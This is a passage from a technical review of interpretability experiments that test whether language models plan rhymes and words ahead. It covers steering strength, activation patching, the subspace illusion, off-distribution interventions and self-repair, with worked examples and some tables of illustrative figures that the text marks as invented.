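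Hanna and Ameisen tested Chinese measure words by suppressing the features for one sentence's noun, boosting those for another sentence's noun, and checking whether the measure word changed to match the new noun. The success rate rose with model size from 20% to 52%, and was about half as high when they froze the other features. They chose the ten test sentences because the larger models already handled them well, so these rates are weak evidence about measure words in general.

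In a replacement experiment on couplets, the features for the original rhyme were multiplied by −3 at the end of the first line, and those for a new rhyme by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But this intervention changes the cue, so it can't distinguish a model that plans the rhyme ahead from one that looks back at the cue only when it needs the rhyming word.

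### Steering along an average difference

Transcoders are expensive to train and exist for only some models. Maar and colleagues used steering vectors instead, which allowed them to test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer from one rhyme to another, they calculated

s = m(μ₂ − μ₁)

h′ = h + s

where μ₁ is the average activation over first lines with the original rhyme, μ₂ is the average over first lines with the new one, and m is 1.5. (Their printed formula uses sums, but their text describes averages.) The scale has a natural meaning. With m = 1, the vector moves the average line of the first group exactly onto the average of the second. Maar and colleagues found that this often worked, but that 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results.

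The experiment had these steps:

1. Choose ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ake", and generate 105 first lines for each.
2. Calculate the averages from 85 of these lines, and keep the other 20 for testing.
3. Add the vector at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.
4. Sample 50 second lines for each test line, which gives 1,000 couplets for each change of rhyme.
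5. Count how often the second line takes the new rhyme, and compare this with how often the model rhymes correctly without steering.

The experiment tested 20 changes of rhyme per model. In nearly all the models, the steered model produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed with the first line. The steered rate was much lower only in Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

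Maar and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, which may have inflated the rates and makes them harder to interpret. Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, but this may just change the sound of the cue. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the 23 models respond to steering than that they all store a plan at the line break.

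Unaltered runs of Gemma2 9B also provide evidence of planning. One sparse autoencoder feature responded to words that rhyme with "night". It was also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme was due. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was not active at line breaks, and steering at line breaks did not work.

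The steering vectors seem to encode a rhyme sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight", sampling 500 second lines for each estimate. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They had only a handful of suitable couplets for calculating these vectors, which may have weakened the effect. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

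Steering between answers was less effective than steering between rhymes. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward another produced that other noun much less often than the model normally did when asked for it. Maar and colleagues think information about the answer is probably spread over several layers and positions, so changing one is not enough.

The "is" or "are" task shows why the intended outcome needs its own measure. When Gemma3 27B should have written "is 1" and the researchers used a vector to steer it towards "are 3", it wrote "are" in 53% of cases but never wrote "3". When they steered it in the opposite direction, "is" and "1" appeared at almost the same rate, about 9%. The planned number may therefore explain some of the verb changes on this task, but it can't explain most of them.

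### Reporting the strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers usually choose the steering strength by ad hoc tuning. Too little has no useful effect, and too much degrades the output. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests of vectors for personality traits at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, expression of the trait peaked at a low to moderate level and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Reporting only the best strength would hide this pattern.

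The following dose curve for a couplet experiment uses invented figures. A strength of 1 is the average difference between the two groups of lines:

| Strength | Lines with the new rhyme | Lines with the new rhyme, random direction | Coherent lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 55% | 2% | 97% |
| 2 | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 5 | 35% | 4% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% | 5% |

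The results at strengths of 0.5 and 1 are the most convincing, because the new rhyme is already common, the lines are still coherent and a random vector of the same length has almost no effect. If the new rhyme had appeared only at a strength of 5, when more than half the lines were incoherent, the experiment would be weak evidence of how the network normally writes. A full report would also give the rate of the original rhyme, since steering can remove one rhyme without producing the other.

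A multiplier means little unless the reader knows the size of what it multiplies. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 for average differences, 100 for a vector made from sparse-autoencoder features and 400 for one made from probe weights, because the vectors had different lengths. A feature's multiplier is best given relative to its activity on ordinary text. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym in three languages. They used six times the feature's natural activity, and the answer switched at about four times in each language. The switching point is useful to report because it shows how far beyond the normal range the researchers had to go.

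Steering strength is harder to compare across models. *Planning or Improvisation?* objects that the same multiplier steers some models much more strongly than others, because the length of the average difference was 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because a multiplier of 1.5 moves a line by 1.5 times the gap between the two groups in any model, and the vector's length matters only relative to the size of that model's activations. It would be sensible to report the ratio ‖s‖ / ‖h‖ along with the multiplier.

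The same paper tests feature strength more systematically in small open models. It suppresses features for a prompt's natural rhyme and injects a feature for a different word, at eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 and at every position in the prompt. Across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, the effect declined steadily as strength increased from 1, so testing only 25 would have missed most of it.

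The paper recommends reporting absolute probabilities, because an effect can be tiny even when the ratio is large. In one case, steering made a word 157 times as likely, but its probability was only 0.0000045. The paper calls an effect behavioural if the word's probability reaches at least 0.1. Only two of the seven combinations met this standard. The choice of feature mattered more than the steering strength. Replacing one injected feature with another for the same rhyme raised the best ratio in one combination from 3.5 to 33,860.

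### Controls for the direction and the position

Steering was most effective at the last token of the prompt in six of these combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. The prompts ended just before the rhyme, so this token came immediately before the word being measured. To find out whether that position was special to rhymes, the paper injected ten random features in each of three models and recorded the probability of each feature's own favourite word. This also usually peaked at the last token, but at a much lower level:

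| Model | Chosen feature | Best random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.0000036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.009 | 0.0023 |

In Gemma and Llama, then, the size of the effect depended on which feature was chosen, but the position where the effect was largest did not. Almost any direction that promotes a word has the most influence just before the network outputs the next token. A sweep over positions is informative when its results differ from this pattern, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

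Researchers should also check that a feature is active before claiming to have suppressed it. In all seven combinations, the features that the paper suppressed were already inactive at the last token, so pushing them below zero removed nothing and only added a second steering direction. When this step was left out in three of the Qwen combinations, the effect was 96%, about 33% and about 7% of its original size. Researchers who suppress one word and inject another should therefore report the effect of each intervention separately.

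### When a strong push inserts a new goal

There is no evidence that "green" was among Claude 3.5 Haiku's candidate endings before the researchers injected it. The injection shows that the model can use a word represented at the line break to write a line that leads to that word. Showing that the model itself had stored "rabbit" there required two other findings: the "rabbit" features were active in the unaltered run, and suppressing them changed the ending.

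Boosting a feature that promotes a word can produce what looks like planning even where the model probably had no plan. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promoted a particular rhyme word and boosted them in fragments of TinyStories, where they thought strong planning was unlikely. In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl saw a cat and followed it. With a "night" feature boosted, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night" instead. The phrase "in the" prepares for "night", but the researchers had supplied that goal by boosting the feature.

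The steering strengths tested were three, five and seven times the original activity. Steering too hard made the models put the word where it didn't fit, or write only that word. In a separate test, steering toward nouns from the "a" or "an" task often produced the noun but seldom an article before it, so a network can output an injected word without preparing for it.

An injected word can also appear far too early. In one test, *Planning or Improvisation?* injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B and let the model write the whole next line. "Around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the injection did not redirect the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the prompt's original rhyme.

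The usual score would have missed this and suggested a small success, because the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38. Some of those lines had begun with the injected word, "around", and then repeated it or rhymed with it. Among lines where "around" had not appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 to 4. Researchers should therefore record where the injected word appears as well as whether it appears.

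Comparing how strongly different alternatives must be injected may help to distinguish a plan that was already there from one that the researcher inserted. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its features for Texas with features for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger injection, and they suggest that such content fits less naturally into the computation already under way. The same comparison could be made with couplets. If the network already represents "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes, replacing one with the other should take a weaker injection than replacing either with "green".

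## Testing whether the steps before the outcome change

A network could store a rhyme at the end of the first line but use it only to choose the last word of the second. An intervention that changes the stored rhyme would change the last word in such a network too, so that result doesn't show that the network chose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.

The "around" injection in *Planning or Improvisation?* cut the average line from 7.4 words to 6.1 without redirecting the rhyme, so a change in the middle of the line isn't enough to show backward planning either. The new words must also make the new outcome more likely. Two studies have tried to measure this in couplets, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

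### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues check whether a second line still points towards its rhyme when the first line is missing. The test has five steps:

1. Steer the network towards a new rhyme by adding an average-difference vector at the end of the first line, and let it write the second line.
2. Delete the first line, and with it the steered token.
3. Delete the last word of the second line.
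4. Ask the network to supply the missing word.
5. Count how often that word has the target rhyme.

The researchers run the same test on unsteered lines, counting how often the first line's own rhyme appears. Because a network sometimes produces a common rhyme by accident, they also calculate the average rate at which the study's other rhymes appear and use it as a chance baseline.

In one example, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering towards "-ain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". Many nouns could follow "enduring every", but "rain" is an obvious continuation of "enduring sun and", so the words before the rhyme lead to it much better in the steered line than in the original.

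Without steering, all 23 models scored above chance. Scores with steering were close to those without it, so the vector apparently changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

The topic of the first line, rather than planning, could explain some of the unsteered scores. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, so the second line may mention the moon, and a network finishing a line about the moon may well write "light" without having planned a rhyme. The steered scores are better evidence because the first line then has a different rhyme from the one the vector promotes. But the vector comes from lines that end in words such as "night" and "bright", so it may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. Maar and colleagues rebuilt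 some of their training sets so that no single word dominated, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

An experiment on Gemma3 27B also used the regeneration score, this time while blocking the second line from attending to parts of the first. The model did badly when both the first line's last word and the line break were blocked. It still planned well when only one was blocked, but the regeneration score was highest when neither was, so both tokens seem to influence the words leading up to the rhyme.

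### Where the line begins to change

A line can pass the regeneration test because of a two-word phrase at its end, so the score doesn't show how early the preparation starts. To find out, Maar and colleagues gave each network a couplet that it had written without steering, and recorded its next-token predictions with and without the steering vector. If p and q are the unsteered and steered predictions at one position, the difference between them is

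KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. They counted the positions where this exceeded 1 and the positions where the most likely token changed. Both runs contain the same words, so a difference late in the line can't be a side effect of different wording earlier on.

In one couplet, Gemma3 27B was steered from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme. After the opening word "Now", the most likely next word changed from "it" to "all", although the KL divergence was still below 1. At a later comma, both measures showed a change.

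Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally had more affected positions, but the position of the first change varied much less with size. The base Gemma2 models had unusually high KL values that the other measures did not match, so a KL threshold of 1 may not mean the same thing in every model. Starting early is also not always an advantage, since some models produced the rhyming word before the line reached a natural end.

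These measures detect any change, including changes unrelated to the rhyme. The "around" injection would score highly on them. Comparing it with the injection of a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change is specific to the new rhyme.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, so it is easy to check whether steering changes the article in the expected direction. Maar and colleagues used 20 ordered pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". They began every prompt with two example questions, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so that the models would answer with an article and a noun. Steering a model towards "heart" on a question about an eye made "an" less common and "a" more common. Articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

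The researchers counted articles and nouns separately, so we can't tell from the totals how often the two changed together. This matters because, in their "is" or "are" task, steering often changed the verb without changing the number. It would be more informative to report how often a steered answer contained both the new noun and its article.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues also traced how a stored rhyme reaches the middle of the line in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and looked for positions around the middle of the second line where this strongly changed the next-token predictions. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 with those from the steered run.

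The score is the logit difference between the first token of the steered continuation and the first token of the unsteered one. The share recovered is calculated the same way as for patching between prompts, so it would be 100% if the two heads had the full effect of steering.

| Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | Recovered | Unsteered score | Patched score | Steered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
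| every trick | sun and rain | 89% | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 |
| in vain | quite sick | 59% | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 |
| day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 |

In the first row, the score compares "sun" with "every", and neither is the rhyming word, so the heads affect the choice of words that lead up to the rhyme. In the last row, the patched model still preferred its original continuation, even though the heads recovered 66% of the effect.

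Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the prediction only at certain positions, usually towards the end. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then convert the information into particular words. When the model answered questions, these heads contributed little and a different head seemed to matter, so this is not a general planning mechanism.

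The evidence comes from four couplets, at positions chosen because steering had a large effect there. It shows how an injected rhyme reaches the middle of the line. One could test whether the model's own rhymes take the same route by ablating the two heads while the model writes normally and checking whether the regeneration score falls.

### Does the new line favour the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning in Qwen-3 models by comparing two versions of the second line. They took couplets that a model had rhymed correctly and replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, as described earlier. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

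Next, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They had the model finish each one while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, so they conclude that there was little strong backward planning.

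Hanna and Ameisen also had the models finish both lines without steering. The original rhyme appeared almost 100% of the time after the original line and nearly 60% of the time after the steered line. They point out that they had selected couplets that already rhymed. The models also chose the most likely token at each step, so a model given its own line again would repeat its earlier choice. This practically guaranteed the figure of almost 100%, so the gap may not mean that the original line suited the original rhyme better.

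Steering changed the middle of the line in the larger models. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before they diverged. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines sampled at random from the unsteered model. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than random sampling. The larger models therefore wrote different words before the new rhyme, but those words made the rhyme hardly any more likely, although these models' results leaned slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts.

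### Steering towards a word in prose

Most of the rhyme features in the Qwen-3 couplets represented sounds, but a small minority of couplets involved a "say X" feature, which promotes one particular word. For example, a "say night" feature could be active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model might use such features to prepare for a word a short distance ahead.

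They tested this in the TinyStories experiment described earlier, using 100 fragments of 5 to 15 tokens. For each model, they used the ten words with the most features of this kind. A continuation had to meet three criteria:

- **It contained the word.** A program checked this.
- **It was coherent up to that word.** Claude judged this, and agreed with human ratings on 80% of a sample of 100.
- **The preceding words had adapted to fit it.** The researchers judged this by hand for 100 continuations per model that met the first two criteria and had changed before the word appeared.

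Successful continuations included "had a recurring dream" and "her own", and the unsteered text had no similar phrases. Larger models produced the chosen word and adapted to it more often, but their text was no more coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations met all three criteria.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may prepare for a word by promoting short phrases that end in it. That would be backward planning, but only over two or three words. They are cautious about this because the evidence is qualitative. Adaptation is also hard to judge by eye, since phrases such as "in the" are common in stories anyway. If raters also judged unsteered continuations, without knowing which were which, the results would show how often text seems to have adapted by chance.

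### Why the two couplet tests disagree

Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also ask different questions:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line when the model supplies the last word | Removed | Kept |
| Steering at that point | Off | On, in the main comparison |
| Compared with | Rates of other rhymes, and scores for unsteered lines | The original line, finished under the same steering |
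| Evidence of backward planning | The line alone suggests its rhyme more often than chance | The steered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line does |

The regeneration test is easier to pass. With the first line removed and steering off, the rest of the second line is the only source of information about the missing word, so even a weak hint can raise the score above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme at the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. It can't easily hide a large one, because the model still missed the new rhyme more than half the time, and a line that prepared well for it could have raised the success rate a lot.

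Hanna and Ameisen's test controls better for topic, because both versions of the second line follow the same first line. But it depends on finding the right features. Their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, and those it found often represented single vowels or consonants. An average-difference vector includes everything that differs between two groups of lines, so it may give the model a more complete goal.

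The results are compatible if most models adjust a few words near the end of the line and seldom organise the whole line around the rhyme. The regeneration scores support some backward planning in all 23 models, but a short final phrase could produce these scores, so "universal" is a strong description. Hanna and Ameisen's null result is good evidence against strong preparation in the Qwen-3 models they tested, but weaker evidence against slight preparation.

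### A combined test

A better test would remove the first line and turn off steering, as Maar and colleagues did, and compare the steered line with the original, as Hanna and Ameisen did. Let c₀ be the original second line and c₁ the steered one, both without their last words. Let P(old | c) and P(new | c) be the total probabilities of words with the old and new rhymes after c. Then

shift = log [P(new | c₁) / P(old | c₁)] − log [P(new | c₀) / P(old | c₀)]

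A positive shift means that the odds of the new rhyme over the old one are higher after the steered line than after the original line. Suppose, with invented figures, that "-ick" words have a probability of 4% and "-ain" words 2% after "enduring every", while the probabilities are 1% and 40% after "enduring sun and". The odds of "-ain" over "-ick" rise from 0.5 to 40, a factor of 80, so the shift is the natural log of 80, or about 4.4.

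The full experiment could have these steps:

1. Choose pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word and mean nearly the same thing. Ma and Rui used "I never knew the depth of such grief" and the same line ending in "pain". This keeps the topic almost constant while the rhyme changes.
2. Let the network write freely after each line, and calculate the shift between the two sets of second lines. This measures backward planning in ordinary writing.
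3. Patch or steer the "grief" run towards the rhyme for "pain", and calculate the shift again. This tests whether the stored rhyme causes the preparation.
4. Repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same length.
5. Score every line, whether or not it ended in the intended rhyme, and report separately those in which a word with the new rhyme appeared early.
6. Repeat the calculation with the last two, three and four words removed.

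One of Ma and Rui's patched lines shows why a measurement is necessary. After the patch, the "grief" prompt led to "as though the sky had lost its rain". "Sky" might have been a step towards "rain", but a sky can also lose its light or its colour, and a reader can't tell which ending the earlier words make more likely.

The last step would help settle the disagreement about how far ahead the network plans. If the shift is large with one word missing but disappears with three missing, the network is preparing only a short phrase. If the shift remains when half the line is missing, the network has been choosing words to lead to the rhyme for much longer.

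## How interventions produce false evidence

An intervention can change the outcome through a part of the network that normally does nothing. It can also leave the outcome unchanged despite removing something the network normally relies on. Researchers have documented several errors of both kinds, mostly in studies of things other than planning, and each can also occur in a test for a planned rhyme.

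### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it. Researchers who want to isolate one piece of information often patch along a single direction instead. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h(recipient) + [v · (h(donor) − h(recipient))] v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their example is a tiny network that copies a number x from its input to its output y. Its activation has three values:

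h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network gets its answer from h₃. It never reads h₁, and h₂ is always zero. Suppose that a researcher patches from a donor with x = 5 into a recipient with x = 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The donor's activation is (5, 0, 5) and the recipient's is (1, 0, 1), so the difference is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along v is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying 4/√2 by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
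4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output matches the donor's, as if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But h₃, the value the network actually uses, is still 1. The two runs differed in h₁, which has no effect on the output. The patch turned that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output but never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

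Fully replacing h₁ and h₂ changes the activation to (5, 0, 1) but leaves the output at 1. The effect of a patch along one direction therefore disappears when the researcher replaces both values that the direction combines.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task described earlier, in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the network must supply the other. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Earlier research had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little.

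*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces a chosen change in behaviour. It searched both inside GPT-2 small's layer 8 feed-forward block and in the residual stream after it. The block has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output.

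The metric was the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
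| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward block behaves like the one in the tiny network. It loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation does not help. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also closely matches the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. Among the earlier components, only the heads known to send the signal change their output along the residual-stream direction when the names change order.

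Makelov and colleagues then replaced the feed-forward block's weights with random ones, searched again for a direction, and added the effect of the patch to the real block's output. The new direction had a stronger effect than the original. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there reflects the block's place between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it. The researchers expect most feed-forward blocks in this position to contain an illusory direction. Searching for 100 directions at once did not solve the problem.

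The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Some directions changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect again vanished without their disconnected part. This may explain why a well-known method of editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store them.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information, and they make three main objections.

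The first concerns the test that removes the disconnected part. In the tiny network, h₃ is plainly the right answer, but part of its direction (0, 0, 1) does not affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This objection depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. A footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The tiny network can therefore illustrate the illusion without showing whether the test is reliable.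 The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers.

The second objection is that the patch in GPT-2's feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of predictions, on a task the model gets right about 91% of the time. Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. They also show that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but changes no predictions. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several heads share this signal, so a single component is still important if patching it removes half of the logit difference.

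The third objection is that the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts in the test on facts. A direction fitted this way may only return the donor's answer, and may fail on every other fact.

Researchers also disagree more deeply about what a true explanation would be. The feed-forward block might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch might have separated them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely that so many blocks would contain signals that cancel almost perfectly. The random-weights result supports them, because the illusion doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

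Both groups found a good direction in the residual stream, and the dispute suggests some practical checks for anyone who patches along a direction:

- Patch the whole component as well. Be suspicious if this does nothing.
- Remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, rescale the rest, and patch again.
- Compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts. A part that affects the output but hardly varies is probably dormant.
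- Repeat the search with random weights in that component.
- Fit the direction on many prompts, test it on new ones, and count changed outputs as well as logits.

The studies of planned rhymes are less prone to this error. Ma and Rui replaced whole residual-stream activations, so they didn't have to choose a direction. Transcoder features are added to a feed-forward block's output, after the block has discarded most of its internal dimensions. Other errors can still affect both methods.

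### Patches that move the cue and the topic too

Replacing the whole activation avoids the subspace illusion but transfers everything else in the activation. At a line break, this could include the sound of the cue, its meaning, the subject of the poem and a planned word. A network that stores only the sound there will also switch to the donor's rhyme, even though it has not yet chosen a word.

In the experiment on Gemma 2 2B described earlier, the patch made the donor's cue word appear at the start of some lines but did not redirect the rhyme. The activation evidently encoded the cue word, but it may or may not have encoded a plan.

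Closely matched prompts are again the best remedy. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that were identical except for the order of the two names. This is harder with couplets because the cue determines which rhymes are possible, so changing the plan usually means changing the cue as well. Several donors can help to separate them. Suppose that the recipient's first line ends in "grab it" and the network usually continues to "rabbit":

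| Donor's first line | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different rhyme sound | The new rhyme appears | The activation carries a sound or a planned word, not just the subject |
| Different subject, same rhyme sound | The second line changes subject | The activation also carries the subject |
| Same subject and sound, but usually leads to "habit" | "Habit" replaces "rabbit" | The activation carries information that selects a particular word |

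The last donor is the most useful and the hardest to find. Even a positive result would not quite prove that the network had already chosen "habit", because the donor's activation might instead carry a detail from the first line that makes "habit" more likely later. Patching only a direction associated with the word could help distinguish these possibilities, but would bring back the risk of the subspace illusion. Using both kinds of patch makes sense because they tend to fail in different ways.

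### States that the network never reaches by itself

A patched or steered activation may lie outside the range the network produces on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every value comes from a natural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal value of an activation at the disc's right-hand edge with the vertical value of one at the top gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

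One paper measured the effects of three common intervention methods in language models: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a subspace found by a search. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than their baseline. The paper stresses that this does not make the conclusions of studies using these methods wrong, and that the harm depends on what a researcher claims.

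**A worked example.** One of their small networks shows how steering can give the right output by the wrong route. The network sorts four-number activations into classes A and B using three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the units sum to more than zero, the class is A. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

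| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B activations to A. In the first case, the whole effect comes from u₃, which is never active on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both cases as successes, although the first gives no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

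A hidden pathway can also be dormant. When the example was extended with a third class and a context-dependent value, the same steered activation produced A in some contexts and C in others where C would not normally occur. An intervention that seems to work as intended on one set of prompts may therefore behave differently on another.

**Testing for the problem.** The paper suggests a procedure that a researcher could adapt to couplets as follows:

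1. Collect natural activations from first lines that call for the new rhyme, and find the ones closest to the steered activation.
2. Find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and project the steered activation onto them.
3. Subtract the projected activation from the steered one. The remainder, r, is the part outside the local natural range.
4. Add r by itself to many natural activations. If the output hardly changes, r is probably harmless.

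Repeating the intervention with the projected activation to check whether the rhyme still changes also helps, but it isn't decisive either. In the example above, projecting either steered activation onto the range between the two A activations gives their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network computes a total of zero for that average, so it does not classify even the average of two A activations as A.

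*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, automates a simpler check. It measures how far a patched activation a is from the mean μ of normal activations, allowing for their covariance Σ:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

By default, the library flags any activation with D above 2. This threshold would be far too strict for a whole residual-stream activation. If natural activations with 4,096 values followed a normal distribution, a typical one would have a D of about 64. A better threshold would come from natural activations not used to estimate μ and Σ. The library also labels a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. But a patch that correctly changes a plan should have a large effect too, so this label is only a reason to investigate.

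Some interventions deliberately push activations far beyond their natural range. Grant and colleagues cite experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied features by up to 15. The clearest remedy is to use the weakest intervention that works. For patches found by a search, Grant and colleagues tried adding a penalty for moving away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. With a small penalty, activations in a 7-billion-parameter model stayed closer to the natural distribution, and the patches were as accurate as before. In artificial data, directions found with the penalty also worked better on new classes. They warn that a hidden pathway may remain even when activations stay closer to the natural range.

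### When later layers repair the damage

Self-repair can produce the opposite error by hiding a real effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed factual statements. They compared each attention layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the chosen word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they patch in the layer's output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

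The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also harm the later layers that rely on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

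Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

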